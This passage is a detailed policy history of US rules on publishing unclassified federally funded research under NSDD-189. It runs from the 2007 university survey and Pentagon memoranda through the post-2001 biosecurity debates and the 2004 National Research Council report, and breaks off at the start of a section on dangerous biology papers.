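The same universities reported 180 instances in the second half of 2007, according to COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008). Publication restrictions fell slightly, to 91, and bars on foreign nationals fell from 29 to 26. Nearly all the growth came from clauses about export controls and other limits on access, which had been rare in the first survey. Universities refused 15 awards in the first period and 16 in the second. They negotiated different wording in 84 of the later cases and accepted the clause as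 written in 38. Reaching agreement took 67 days on average.

These figures show that agencies were departing from the directive, but not how often, because the associations didn't report the universities' total number of awards. The associations also conceded that better reporting might explain part of the increase. Most of the instances, 118 of 180, involved awards that began with the Defense Department, and 88 of those awards reached the university through an industrial contractor that had passed down its own terms. Awards from HHS accounted for 11.

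Biologists still had some reason for concern, because restrictive terms had begun to appear in grants, which fund most academic biology. The 2007 survey found eight such grants. One gave the government up to 60 days to review a manuscript and submit objections, the same period the Corson panel had proposed in 1982. Universities worried that they would feel obliged to accept the objections to protect future funding. Another grant, from the State Department, required advance notice of findings that might have adverse effects on the public or the agency. The associations noted that the requirement's wording was virtually identical to health department language that a federal court had found unconstitutional in 1991, in a case Stanford University brought.

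### The Pentagon's answer

On 26 June 2008, before the survey was published, John Young, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, issued a memorandum telling the military services to leave fundamental research unrestricted. AAU (2008) credited the survey with helping to prompt it. Young's successor, Ashton Carter, issued a fuller memorandum on 24 May 2010.

The Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010) ties the directive to budget categories, which contracting officers can look up. Basic research counts as fundamental whether a university or a company performs it, and applied research counts if a university performs it on campus. Applied work is excepted if it is highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems or manufacturing technology critical to defence, and if the contract records the restrictions. Carter told officials not to structure or manage unclassified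 fundamental research so that it became subject to export controls. He also told them not to manage it in ways that restricted publication or foreign researchers, except in extremely rare cases that senior managers had approved.

He also addressed contractors, which Young's memorandum had not. Restrictions on a main contract were no longer to apply to a university whose share of the work was fundamental research. Given the survey's figures, this was probably the most useful change. Program managers had to identify fundamental research before they invited proposals. Each service had until 30 June to report its plans for training staff and monitoring compliance.

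Carter's memorandum gave the Pentagon more room to restrict research than Reagan's directive had. The directive allows restrictions that statutes provide for, while the memorandum allows those that "statutes, regulations, or executive orders" require, and an agency can write a regulation without a new law from Congress. The 7000 clause also remained in use after both memoranda. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, guidance from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes it as a continuing problem. The university treats a project that involves controlled defence information as restricted unless the contracting officer certifies in writing that the work is fundamental research.

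### Is the exclusion too wide?

Critics in Congress argue that the exclusion protects research because of how scientists treat it, regardless of what a rival could do with it. In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report on Chinese students and the Chinese military, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China systematically turns open science into weapons, and that calling research "fundamental" "makes it more easily exploitable." The committee cites Pentagon-funded work that it links to Chinese programmes in hypersonics, explosives and AI. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* reports that another investigation by the committee's Republicans found that over two recent years the Pentagon had funded hundreds of projects involving Chinese universities and defence-linked institutes, including many on government blacklists.

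The Corson panel's worry about long-term foreign visitors lends this argument some support. The exclusion covers information such visitors pick up in the laboratory, provided it arises from research the group intends to publish. A foreign postdoc can therefore spend three years absorbing know-how without a licence, even though little of it will ever appear in a paper.

In December 2023 the committee proposed narrowing the exclusion in practice. AIP reported that research institutions would need a licence to use any export-controlled item with "a clear and distinct national security nexus" when they worked with institutions from countries that the United States treats as adversaries. The Computing Research Association (2024) responded that existing measures already covered much of the proposal.

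The university associations COGR and AAU made a broader case for keeping the exclusion as it is. They argued that the government can still classify work that needs protection, and that lesser restrictions cause problems of their own. Negotiations over these restrictions delay the hiring of students and the completion of theses. Barring foreign researchers can breach a university's own rules against discrimination and, in some places, state law. When a university refuses an award, the government loses the expertise it sought.

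These arguments don't fully answer the point about know-how, since an agency is unlikely to classify a whole project because one visitor might learn too much. But the committee's examples come from military engineering and don't show that a foreign government gained a dangerous biological capability through the exclusion. Much of the committee's complaint is also about who the partners are, which the government can address through funding conditions without changing the exclusion. It has begun to do so. NSF plans to bar the researchers it funds from working with blacklisted organisations from fiscal 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*), and the Pentagon has ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

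## Did the rule survive September 11 and the anthrax letters?

NSDD-189 stayed in force after the attacks of 2001. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, reaffirmed it on 1 November that year, and senior officials repeated over the next two years that it was still policy. But Rice was replying to a complaint about export controls, did not mention biology, and kept the directive in place only while the administration carried out a review. Meanwhile, Bush gave more agencies the power to classify research, Congress ordered agencies to protect a category of information it did not define, and the Pentagon drafted rules that would have required approval to publish some unclassified work.

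### The letter to Harold Brown

Rice (2001) was answering Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, who had passed on a policy council's concerns "regarding export controls and fundamental research". She argued, much as the Corson panel had in 1982, that open research keeps the United States ahead in technology, and added that the armed forces relied less and less on their own laboratories for innovations. Although someone had recently posted anthrax spores to news organisations and senators, in attacks that killed five people, she did not discuss whether a terrorist might use a published result.

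Rice wrote that a broad review of technology-transfer controls would begin that year, and that the administration would "review and update as appropriate" the export policies affecting basic research. NSDD-189 would remain in effect "in the interim", she wrote, "and we will ensure that this policy is followed." The directive had never lapsed, so it did not need renewing, and a letter to a private citizen does not bind agencies. The letter was useful to universities because they could quote it. Later writers often left out "in the interim", as the National Research Council's *Policies for Openness and Information Control* (2007) does, for example, when it quotes the promise.

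The review's outcome is hard to trace. In a speech on 10 December 2001, *Globalization, National Security, and Export Controls* (2001), Kenneth Juster, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, announced an internal task force on deemed exports. He called compliance with the deemed-export rule one of the "more perplexing and difficult aspects" of the licensing system. He also reported the opposing argument, that know-how needs stricter control than goods because a country that acquires it can make the product itself. In a November 2002 fact sheet, *Bush Administration Review of Defense Trade Export Policy and National Security* (2002), the administration announced a six-month assessment of defence trade. This may have been part of what Rice had promised, but it dealt with arms exports.

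The National Academies committee on biotechnology and terrorism still described the review as pending in October 2003. The Bush administration does not seem to have published a conclusion about basic research. According to *U.S. Export Controls* (Farkas, 2010), President Barack Obama ordered a new review of the whole export-control system in August 2009, and his White House called the system outdated. As far as the public record shows, Rice's "interim" period never formally ended.

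### More agencies that can classify

In December 2001 President Bush gave the health department the power to classify information. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received it in May 2002, and the Department of Agriculture also received it after the attacks. The EPA had held the power in the 1980s, but used it so rarely that the office supervising classification recommended taking it away. An official told Secrecy News, the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, that the authority had become "like an unnecessary security clearance", valued for its status (*Pentagon Withdraws Proposed Research Controls*, 2002).

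This change let the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds most academic biology, classify a dangerous result itself instead of asking another agency to do it. Biologists had reason to worry, since few of them had ever worked under classification, but the change was consistent with NSDD-189, which relies on classification to restrict research.

Bush also widened the grounds for classification. In March 2003 he amended the governing order so that "national security" expressly included defence against transnational terrorism, as the Congressional Research Service noted. He kept the sentence protecting basic research that is not clearly related to national security, but the broader definition made it easier for an official to argue that work on a dangerous pathogen was related.

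### The Pentagon's draft

In March 2002 the Department of Defense proposed controls on research that went further than the directive allowed. The department already required a protection plan for each weapons programme, and its draft regulation, *Mandatory Procedures for Research and Technology Protection Within the DoD* (2002), would have extended such protection back to the research stage. Managers would have applied a new label, "critical research technology", to information that "may be important" to keeping a military advantage once the research led to a weapon or other system. The label could have covered unclassified work, including basic research. Nobody could have released a labelled document to the public or to any foreign entity without a formal review, and each document would have carried a warning of administrative or criminal sanctions.

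The drafters cited NSDD-189 and acknowledged that fundamental research was normally unrestricted. They also told officials not to label anything that the arms-export regulations define as public domain. One reader told Secrecy News that this exception would probably exempt most unclassified fundamental research. The exception may have been weaker than it looked, because government-funded research loses its public-domain status once specific access controls apply to it, and an official could have argued that the label was such a control.

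Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the military. In April 2002 Don DeYoung of the Naval Research Laboratory argued in *Proposed Security Controls on Defense Research White Paper* (2002) that the draft contradicted national policy and could expose people to prosecution for publishing unclassified research. He pointed out that the draft's definition left out only unimportant research, and he expected managers to label their own projects critical to protect their budgets. DeYoung found that all five pieces of evidence security officials had offered for tighter control concerned technology, not research. Universities, companies and other outside organisations did 64 percent of the Pentagon's basic and applied research, so the rules would have reached well beyond military laboratories.

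On 9 May 2002 the *Boston Globe* reported that the Pentagon had decided to withdraw the draft because of "bitter opposition" from universities. The Pentagon would not immediately confirm this, but the draft never took effect. NSDD-189 gave critics a clear argument that the draft violated existing policy. It is less clear how much that argument influenced the outcome, compared with the practical objections or the universities' readiness to refuse contracts. Duke University, for example, had renegotiated two Defense Department contracts that required review before publication and had turned down a third.

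### "Sensitive" research

The same month as the Pentagon's draft, Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told agencies to guard against inappropriate disclosure of government information that could help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. The guidance he attached also told them to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information related to homeland security. It did not define the phrase, though it asked agencies to weigh the benefits of open scientific exchange case by case. The memorandum concerned information the government already held, but scientists feared that agencies would apply the same label to research they funded.

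Congress then wrote the phrase "sensitive but unclassified" into law. Section 892 of the Homeland Security Act of November 2002 requires the president to set procedures for agencies to "identify and safeguard" homeland security information of this kind. Congress did not define "sensitive" either. Under another section, the new department's research is to be unclassified as far as practicable. This did little to reassure scientists, because they were worried about restrictions on unclassified work.

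The Energy Department had trouble controlling "sensitive" information even before September 11. After allegations of Chinese spying at its laboratories in 1999, Congress set civil penalties for disclosing such information. The department's general counsel concluded in January 2000 that the department could not enforce them, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the department's regulations defined "sensitive". In 1999 the department also listed subjects that its staff and contractors might need an export licence to discuss with foreigners. The biological entries included genome sequences, genetic engineering techniques, vaccines and protective clothing. The list would have covered much of the research on infectious disease if it had been applied to universities.

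In October 2002 the presidents of the National Academies urged the government to keep a clear line between classified and unclassified research. They warned that vague categories leave both scientists and enforcement officials unsure what to withhold, and inevitably "stifle scientific creativity" and weaken national security. Universities had made the same objection to the Pentagon in the 1980s. The objection was stronger in biology, where civilian and military uses draw on much the same basic science and there was no agreed list of dangerous findings.

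Because the directive makes an exception for statutes, an agency could have argued that Section 892 authorised it to restrict sensitive results from universities. But Congress told agencies to safeguard information without mentioning the research that universities do with federal grants, which weakens that argument.

In October 2002 Marburger, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that it was "incorrect" to think the administration was considering reviewing sensitive federally funded research before publication. In April 2003 Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, told university leaders that he did not plan to apply the "sensitive" labels to federally funded research, only to information the government already had.

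On 12 May 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham sent a memorandum to every part of his department, reaffirming NSDD-189 as the basis of its policy on restricting fundamental research. He cited the recommendations of a commission that had counted at least 20 kinds of "sensitive" information in the department, most without a consistent definition. The department was also trying to replace these categories with a single one tied to freedom-of-information law. Abraham's memorandum has received less attention than Rice's letter, but it probably had more practical effect within his department because it went to the officials who would have to follow the policy.

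### The mousepox and poliovirus papers

Most of these disputes were not specific to biology, but two virus experiments raised the question of whether biologists should publish everything they found. In the first, Australian researchers working on pest control altered mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, and unintentionally produced a form that could infect vaccinated mice. The *Journal of Virology* published their paper in 2001. The chief executive of their research centre said there was "every chance" that a similar change to smallpox would make it more virulent. Vaccination is the main protection against smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to overcome that protection.

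In July 2002 researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that they had built a working poliovirus from material ordered from a commercial supplier, without starting from a natural sample. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said it showed that someone could make a bioterror agent without access to a dangerous microbe. This was awkward for the government, which had just tightened its controls on select agents, because limits on who can hold a pathogen do less good if a skilled person can make one.

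Scientists disagreed about how much the papers added to the danger. One critic attacked the poliovirus work in *Science* as a stunt, and Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, replied that informed scientists saw no security concern worth serious consideration. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a House resolution criticising the publication of the poliovirus paper. It urged journals to adopt ethical standards and asked the executive branch to re-examine its policies on publishing federally funded research, including national security directives. The review would have covered NSDD-189, but the resolution never left committee.

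The mousepox paper also showed how little classification, the control that NSDD-189 prescribes, could do in such a case. American officials could not classify work that Australians did in Australia. Even in an American laboratory, a review before the grant award would probably have missed the problem, because the researchers did not expect the result.

### What the journals did

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which published the *Journal of Virology* and ten other journals, faced the question first, when some authors asked to leave out details others would need to repeat their experiments. The society refused because it held that a result nobody can check is not sound science. Its president, Ronald Atlas, told Congress that research articles "must be published intact".

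The society did agree to look harder at what it accepted. It asked reviewers to consider security risks and gave special screening to manuscripts on select agents. Atlas supplied these figures to the National Academies committee:

| | 2002 | January to July 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts submitted | 13,929 | 8,557 |
| Select-agent manuscripts specially screened | 313 | 262 |
| Manuscripts sent to the full publication board | 2 | 0 |

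The board examined about one manuscript in 7,000 in 2002. The figures suggest that journals could screen papers without slowing microbiology much. They are weaker evidence that few dangerous papers existed, because the society mainly screened work on select agents. Neither mousepox virus nor poliovirus was on the select agent list, so the two papers that caused the alarm would have received special screening only if a reviewer or editor had noticed a problem.

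In January 2003 scientists, security officials and editors met at a National Academies workshop, and a meeting of editors and publishers followed. These meetings led to a joint statement in February by 32 editors and scientist-authors, which *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published. The group accepted that an editor might sometimes judge a paper's potential harm to outweigh its benefit to society. In such cases, they wrote, "the paper should be modified, or not be published."

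The following month an ASM journal published a study of proteins that accompany botulinum toxin, after editors had asked the authors to change parts of it for security reasons. That request is hard to reconcile fully with the society's insistence on publishing papers intact.

Scientists disagreed over whether the new reviews were self-censorship or responsible citizenship, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology. The argument continued partly because nobody had told editors what was too dangerous to print. The statement did not conflict with NSDD-189, but it left national security decisions to editors, who usually had no access to intelligence about what terrorists were trying to do.

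### Where this left biologists

On 20 October 2003, Marburger applied NSDD-189 to biology, which Rice's letter had not done, in his *Keynote Address on National Preparedness* (2003) at a biosecurity conference. He quoted the directive at length, then quoted Rice's promise but left out the words "in the interim". He also said that technical information that terrorists might exploit could not responsibly flow "without any scrutiny whatever". He wanted scientists and editors to scrutinise publications, and he praised the February statement. The National Academies committee, whose report had just appeared, had also advised against mandatory controls.

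By then a university biologist could be fairly confident that the administration did not intend to create a general system for approving unclassified papers. But the evidence for this was a letter, some speeches and one department's memorandum, none of which bound a later administration. In December 2005 Bush was still instructing agencies to standardise how they marked and handled sensitive but unclassified information (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Several participants in the National Research Council's regional meetings in 2006 wanted the government to reaffirm the directive again, because universities were still receiving restrictive contract clauses.

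Officials had also not decided how to handle a paper like the one on mousepox if it came from an American laboratory with a federal grant. They could try to classify the finished result or rely on the authors and the journal to hold it back.

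## Why did the 2004 National Research Council report reject secrecy for biology?

In October 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, advised the government not to extend secrecy to unclassified biology. Gerald Fink of the Whitehead Institute chaired the committee, and its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually dated 2004. The committee endorsed NSDD-189, which allows classification where national security requires it. It rejected mandatory controls on other information from the life sciences and refused to support a "sensitive but unclassified" category for biology. It concluded that such controls would be "difficult and expensive with little likely gain in genuine security".

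The committee conceded that a full methods section could give important information to a foreign weapons programme or a terrorist group. But it thought that vague secrecy categories would discourage scientists from biodefence research, and it judged this risk "at present significantly greater" than the risk of accidentally publishing something dangerous, wording that allows for a different judgment later.

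The committee relied on judgment in rejecting secrecy. Rappert (2007) pointed out in *Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits* that the committee did not try to estimate the size of the dual-use threat or compare it with other threats. Its members were also mostly academics. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) later described the 2004 report as largely the scientific community's response to fears of bioterrorism.

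### Nuclear weapons, cryptography and biology

Biologists had little experience of secrecy, so Fink's committee looked at two fields that had more. In nuclear weapons design, secrecy is nearly total and most scientists accept it. The designers work in national laboratories under security clearances. The materials are a second barrier, because someone who understands how a bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes an industrial plant to produce.

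Nuclear secrecy worked largely because the government imposed it while the field was young and only a few people had the expertise, according to *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, an article in the CIA's journal by James Petro, a graduate student at the Joint Military Intelligence College. Physicists had already voluntarily stopped publishing on fission before the United States entered the Second World War.

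Cryptography, the study of codes, instead moved toward openness. Governments dominated it for centuries, until companies needed to protect electronic business and academics took it up. Officials tried to apply export controls to some academic papers and to have the National Security Agency (NSA) vet them. Cryptographers replied that in a well-designed system only the key needs to be secret, and that publishing the rest lets others find and fix its flaws. The government gave up compulsion and accepted an informal arrangement in which cryptographers often send papers to the NSA before publication, even when it hasn't funded the work. Many regard this as good citizenship.

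The National Academies committee's comparison comes out roughly like this:

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain | Pencil and paper, or an ordinary computer | Many pathogens occur in nature, and laboratory equipment is common |
| From result to weapon | Difficult, and so far only states have managed it | Easy, since a flaw in a code is useful at once | In between: there are technical obstacles, but many laboratories could produce enough to do harm |
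| Civilian use | Kept apart from weapons work | Growing with the internet | Dominant |
| Size of field | A small, closed group of weapons designers | About 20 papers a year in the leading journal and 125 at conferences | About 6,000 papers a year from one American society's journals alone |
| Culture of secrecy | Long established | Voluntary cooperation with the NSA | Very little, especially since the US weapons programme ended around 1970 |

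The comparison gives good reasons to think secrecy would be harder to impose in biology, but it doesn't show that secrecy would be less useful there. Scarce uranium still protects people after the physics has become public. Biology has no equivalent barrier, and the committee called it "futile" to imagine physically restricting access to pathogens in the same way. If an attacker can easily obtain the materials, knowledge is a larger share of what he lacks, so withholding it would be more useful. Much of the committee's case therefore depends on whether the government could withhold it.

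The committee did not set out its argument in numbered steps, but it comes down to six premises.

### 1. Open exchange advances science and corrects error

Like the Corson panel, Fink's committee argued that scientists build on one another's results and catch one another's mistakes. Its best biological evidence was the mousepox paper. Publication alerted other scientists that a virus able to overcome vaccination might arise, by design or by accident, so they could begin to think about how to recognise and treat an infection. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) added that useful ideas often come from unrelated fields. The makers of DNA microarrays, which carry very large numbers of short DNA strands on a small surface, borrowed a technique from computer-chip manufacturing, and nobody could have predicted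 which biologists would need to read about chips.

A sceptic can accept all this and still want to withhold a few details. The benefits come from the scientific literature as a whole, which would lose very little if one paper left out one procedure. The committee's concession about methods sections supports this view.

The reply is that other scientists cannot properly check a result without the methods, and that no editor knows in advance which reader will find a mistake or develop a treatment. This is a strong argument against routinely withholding methods, but a much weaker one against withholding a single alarming detail, since science would lose something without it, but perhaps not much.

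### 2. The same biology serves medicine, defence and attack

Some methods for weakening a virus to make a live vaccine also have offensive uses. The National Academies committee noted that NIH's list of biodefence priorities included studies of how pathogens suppress the immune system, and that the same studies would look "provocative" if a hostile government carried them out. The difference is the purpose, which an official cannot determine from a description of the experiment. The committee concluded that nobody could draw the boundary between legitimate and prohibited research in advance or in general terms.

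Yet some people did try to draw a line. George Poste, who chaired a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, proposed a category of "constrained knowledge", under which research would continue but the public could not see some of the data. Raymond Zilinskas and Jonathan Tucker suggested guidelines for restricting publication and listed kinds of research that posed a dilemma. The committee itself named seven classes of experiment that worried it. Officials could presumably use such lists to decide what to classify.

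The lists suggest why classifying biology by subject would go badly. Zilinskas and Tucker's list, which Rappert reproduces, included sequencing the genomes of human pathogens and developing sprays that deliver medicines. A secrecy rule based on it would cover a lot of ordinary medical research. The committee's seven classes are also broad, but it meant them to start a discussion about each experiment and was adamant that they did not define a "sensitive" category. So the premise counts heavily against classifying biology by subject, but less against classifying a particular result after someone has examined it, which the committee was willing to allow.

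### 3. The knowledge is held worldwide

The committee concluded that the United States could not keep biological knowledge inside its borders, and that restricting its own scientists would mainly hold them back. Publishers around the world produced well over 10,000 life-science journals in 2003. Medline, the biomedical index, listed 491,620 new articles in 2001, up from 449,109 three years earlier. China planned to increase its funding for plant biotechnology by 400 percent by 2005, and a Brazilian group had sequenced the genome of a bacterium that attacks crops. About half of NIH's technical staff were not American citizens.

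These figures show that many countries can do molecular biology, but those countries may not already have a particular new result, and American secrecy might delay its spread. Some potential attackers also lack the skills of a national laboratory. The committee acknowledged that some groups may be unable to isolate or grow dangerous organisms, which was one of its reasons for securing existing collections. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, later said that only "a thin wall of terrorist ignorance and inexperience" protected the country.

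The committee argued that alarming papers usually contain less new information than they seem to. It reviewed three: the mousepox paper, the poliovirus synthesis, and a 2002 comparison of a smallpox protein with its counterpart in the virus used for vaccination. It reported that scientists had regarded the poliovirus synthesis as "a foregone conclusion" and that the method was too laborious to give a terrorist any technical advantage. The mousepox team had used techniques that were already published.

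But the committee called it "somewhat surprising" that the mousepox virus killed vaccinated animals, and publishing that part of the result did tell readers something new. If an American laboratory had made the discovery, secrecy might have delayed another group from repeating it. The committee did not estimate how long the delay would have been, or whether defenders could have used the time as effectively without the paper.

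### 4. The field is too large and dispersed to screen

The volume of publication makes this premise plausible. Even if only a tiny fraction of papers raised concern, someone would have to screen all of them to find those few. Biologists also work in far more places than weapons designers do, and a system that covered techniques as well as listed pathogens would apply in many of those places.

Secrecy on this scale would need background checks, guards, secure storage and regular inventories. The academies' cost figures are not much help in judging the expense, because they cover nuclear weapons rather than biology and differ more than tenfold. Fink's committee cited an estimate of roughly $75 billion for secrecy in the American nuclear weapons programme between 1940 and 1995, while the 2006 committee put it at about $1 trillion for almost the same period.

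However, the American Society for Microbiology had already shown that journals could do some screening. Fink's committee also relied on screening, since it wanted hundreds of local committees to watch for worrying experiments.

The committee's position is consistent if the difficulty comes from making secrecy compulsory. An editor already reading a manuscript can ask one more question about it with little extra effort. A government that requires secrecy has to define what it covers, find people who break the rules and punish them, and it has to deal with conference talks and conversations too. The size of the field is therefore a good argument against policing all of it, but gives little reason not to look for a small number of dangerous results.

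### 5. Universities exclude classified work

The committee considered the loss of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers perhaps the most important drawback of secrecy. They do much of the work in biology and are often the best people in fast-moving fields, but the government would lose them because major universities keep classified research off campus or in separate buildings.

Universities could change these rules. The Georgia Institute of Technology runs a programme for classified research on campus, and an official there told the National Research Council's 2007 committee that no policy stopped faculty or students from doing "any kind of research they want to pursue". On this view, universities are partly responsible for the loss, and the government shouldn't have to treat their preferences as fixed.

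Changing campus policy would solve only part of the problem. Researchers would still need clearances, which normally go only to citizens, and biology depends heavily on foreign students and postdocs. Those with clearances would find it harder to publish and discuss their work, and their careers depend on doing both. John Hennessy, then president of Stanford University, told the 2007 committee that putting restricted research in separate units would "segregate the participants" from the rest of the university. This separation would be a serious loss if the government classified whole areas of infectious-disease research, but a small one if it classified three or four projects a year.

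### 6. Vague categories deter people from biodefence research

The committee feared that scientists would avoid studying infectious diseases, where the country most needed them, if they didn't know which results the government would call "sensitive" but did know that the penalties might be severe. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies used 56 different designations for sensitive but unclassified information, with no government-wide policy on how to apply them.

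The evidence that scientists were leaving the field was much weaker. The committee reported that some laboratories had destroyed archived samples and exchanged less material because of the select agent rules, but it gave no count of people who had left or decided not to enter.

Funding was also drawing scientists into biodefence research. NIH alone received $1.5 billion for it in the 2003 budget. Working with select agents required background checks and locked laboratories, but nearly 15,000 people were approved to do it by 2008. That figure comes from *Biological Proliferation and Terrorism*, a chapter in the 2008 report of a federal commission on weapons of mass destruction.

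These numbers suggest that scientists will put up with a lot of regulation if they can see what it covers. They don't refute the committee, because the select agent rules are strict but fairly clear, and a scientist can look up the list before she begins. With a "sensitive" category, she might learn that her work is covered only after three years, when she has a result and a student who needs to publish it. The premise is therefore an argument against vagueness, and it would mostly not apply to a secrecy category with a narrow and precise definition.

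### Would secrecy gain little?

The committee concluded that controls would be "difficult and expensive" and would add little security. It had good reasons to expect the first, because secrecy would slow research, exclude students and discourage people from studying infectious disease. But these harms do not show that the gain in security would be small, since secrecy might still keep a dangerous method from someone who would use it.

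That claim depends mostly on the worldwide spread of knowledge. If a terrorist can read a similar paper from Australia or Brazil, an American restriction keeps very little from him. The lack of a clear boundary and the size of the field add some support, because they make any system likely to miss dangerous papers and delay harmless ones.

Fink also argued that open communication "offers the best security against bioterrorism" because it speeds up the detection and cure of disease. If he was right, secrecy harms security whenever it slows research, so the net gain could be small even when secrecy keeps something from an attacker. His argument requires defenders to turn a published result into a test, drug or vaccine before an attacker can turn it into a weapon. The committee gave plausible examples of how defenders might use a paper, but it didn't compare how quickly each side could do this.

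The committee's premises give good support for rejecting a general system of control over unclassified biology. Some people on the security side agreed, including Petro, who called general federal restriction of the life sciences impractical and thought it "could be disastrous", partly because it would hinder work on vaccines and treatments. The government's account of the 2001 anthrax letters also fits the committee's view. In August 2008 the Justice Department identified an Army researcher as the sole perpetrator, and investigators traced the bacteria to one flask at the Army's biodefence centre. Someone with that access would not need journal articles to carry out an attack. But this is a single case, and a different attacker might depend much more on published work.

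The argument against secrecy is weakest for a rare result that is new, known to only one laboratory, and has no countermeasure. Knowledge of it has not yet spread worldwide, nobody needs to screen thousands of papers to find it, and keeping it secret would exclude few students. The committee left classification available for such a case, but classifying an unexpected result from an ordinary grant is difficult.

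### What the committee proposed instead

Fink's committee wanted scientists to consider the risks before they began an experiment. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that informed scientists and medical experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or, if someone already had, before publication "in full detail". They were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
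2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon.

The list covered only microbes and their products because the committee considered these the most immediate danger. The committee expected the list to grow. It stressed that many such experiments could benefit public health and that banning them without careful assessment might weaken the country's defences.

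The report proposed basing the reviews on a system that biologists already knew. After scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering, NIH issued guidelines under which universities set up institutional biosafety committees. About 400 of these committees had registered with NIH by 2003. Under the proposal, a researcher would indicate on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee could approve the project or refer it to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national panel. That panel, and possibly the director of NIH, would then decide whether the project could go ahead.

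These reviews were to cover universities, companies and government laboratories, regardless of who paid for the research. So the committee opposed compulsory controls on information but was willing to let a national body stop an experiment. Unless Congress passed a statute allowing this, it would be hard to reconcile with the directive, which the committee also endorsed and which bans restrictions on the "conduct" of unclassified research.

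The report preferred self-governance at the publication stage. Journals would decide what to print, as a group of editors had announced in February 2003, and the government would not regulate them. A new advisory board of scientists and security experts would help editors develop their procedures, advise on particular manuscripts if asked, and keep the list of experiments up to date. Its review of manuscripts would be close to the voluntary arrangement in cryptography, although the board would see only a few papers. HHS set up the board in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and it began full operation in June 2005.

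The committee's other recommendations were less controversial. It asked scientific societies to teach their members about misuse, and argued that biologists have a moral duty to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to biological weapons. It wanted the government to rely on existing law to secure pathogens, and wanted intelligence and law enforcement agencies to keep in regular contact with biologists. It also called for an international forum because, according to the National Academies summary, oversight in the United States alone would "ultimately afford little protection". The committee had made much the same argument against American secrecy, and acknowledged that the argument also applied to its own plan.

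Critics mostly thought the plan relied too much on trust. Petro observed that the Asilomar approach's appeals to personal integrity would not deter a researcher with bad intentions. Elisa Harris told the academies' 2007 committee that the country needed both self-governance and regulation. David Relman of Stanford doubted that the local committees could do the job, because nobody had taught their members how to think about the misuse of science.

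The commission on weapons of mass destruction was blunter in 2008, five years after Fink's committee reported. It found "no clear procedures, structures, or support systems" for handling dual-use research. It said that most biologists saw their work as an absolute good, guarded their independence jealously, and had never had an event like the first nuclear explosion to make them think about security. It wanted the next administration to set up a national system of review and oversight. It did not ask for a new secrecy category, so its disagreement with Fink's committee was more about who should oversee experiments than about whether to publish the results.

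### The academies' later reports

The first test of the committee's reasoning was the question of whether the government should limit access to the genome sequences of pathogens. *Seeking Security* (2004), by another National Research Council committee, recommended no change to the policy of rapid and unrestricted release. The study's sponsors included the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to the press release *U.S. Report Supports Unrestricted Access to Pathogen Genomes* (2004).

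The committee even rejected a requirement that users register with a name, address and institution, which many participants at its workshop had at first considered a reasonable compromise. A determined attacker could get the same data from another country, or from one of the many copies that companies and research centres had already downloaded. Scientists also worried that rivals would learn what they were working on. The committee called the choice between security and openness "a false dichotomy", going further than Fink's committee, which had weighed one risk against another. But it accepted that officials might classify genome data in unusual cases, and it wanted scientists and security experts to meet regularly in case future advances justified restrictions.

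The National Research Council's 2007 committee also supported NSDD-189, in more cautious terms. The directive's premise, it wrote, is that openness in research is important enough to justify the risk that adversaries will benefit too. The committee recommended that agencies write the directive's principles into their grants and contracts with universities. The council's *Beyond 'Fortress America'* (2009) extended the academies' criticism to export controls and visas. It described both systems as "broken", as FYI's *Reform Export and Visa Controls, Says Report* (2009) noted.

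The most important qualification came from the 2006 Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee. It reaffirmed NSDD-189, repeated most of the 2004 arguments, and added that restrictions might create a black market in information that would be harder to monitor than an open one. But it accepted that the government and scientists might need to restrict research or its publication in rare cases, which it admitted it had "labored without much success" to define.

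The 2004 committee thought an explicit recipe for making and delivering a weapon might qualify for secrecy, but it could not settle what counted as a recipe. It suggested that others explore a test based on what the research does, such as whether it deliberately exploits a serious weakness in public health, and it looked to the new NSABB to develop specific guidelines. The 2007 committee also acknowledged that some results might need restriction, but wrote that how to decide, and who should do it, "is not clear".

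## What happened when finished biology papers looked dangerous?

Between 2005 and 2012, federal officials worried about several biology papers that scientists had already finished and sent to journals. Under NSDD-189, the government could either classify a paper or let it be published. Officials classified none of these papers, and journals eventually published them all. In the dispute over H5N1 influenza, the NSABB, the advisory board that HHS had set up after the 2004 report, sought a third option. It advised two journals to leave out key details, which researchers with a legitimate need could obtain separately. Nobody found a workable way to share the details with only those researchers, and in March 2012 the board changed its advice.

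### Botulinum toxin in the milk supply

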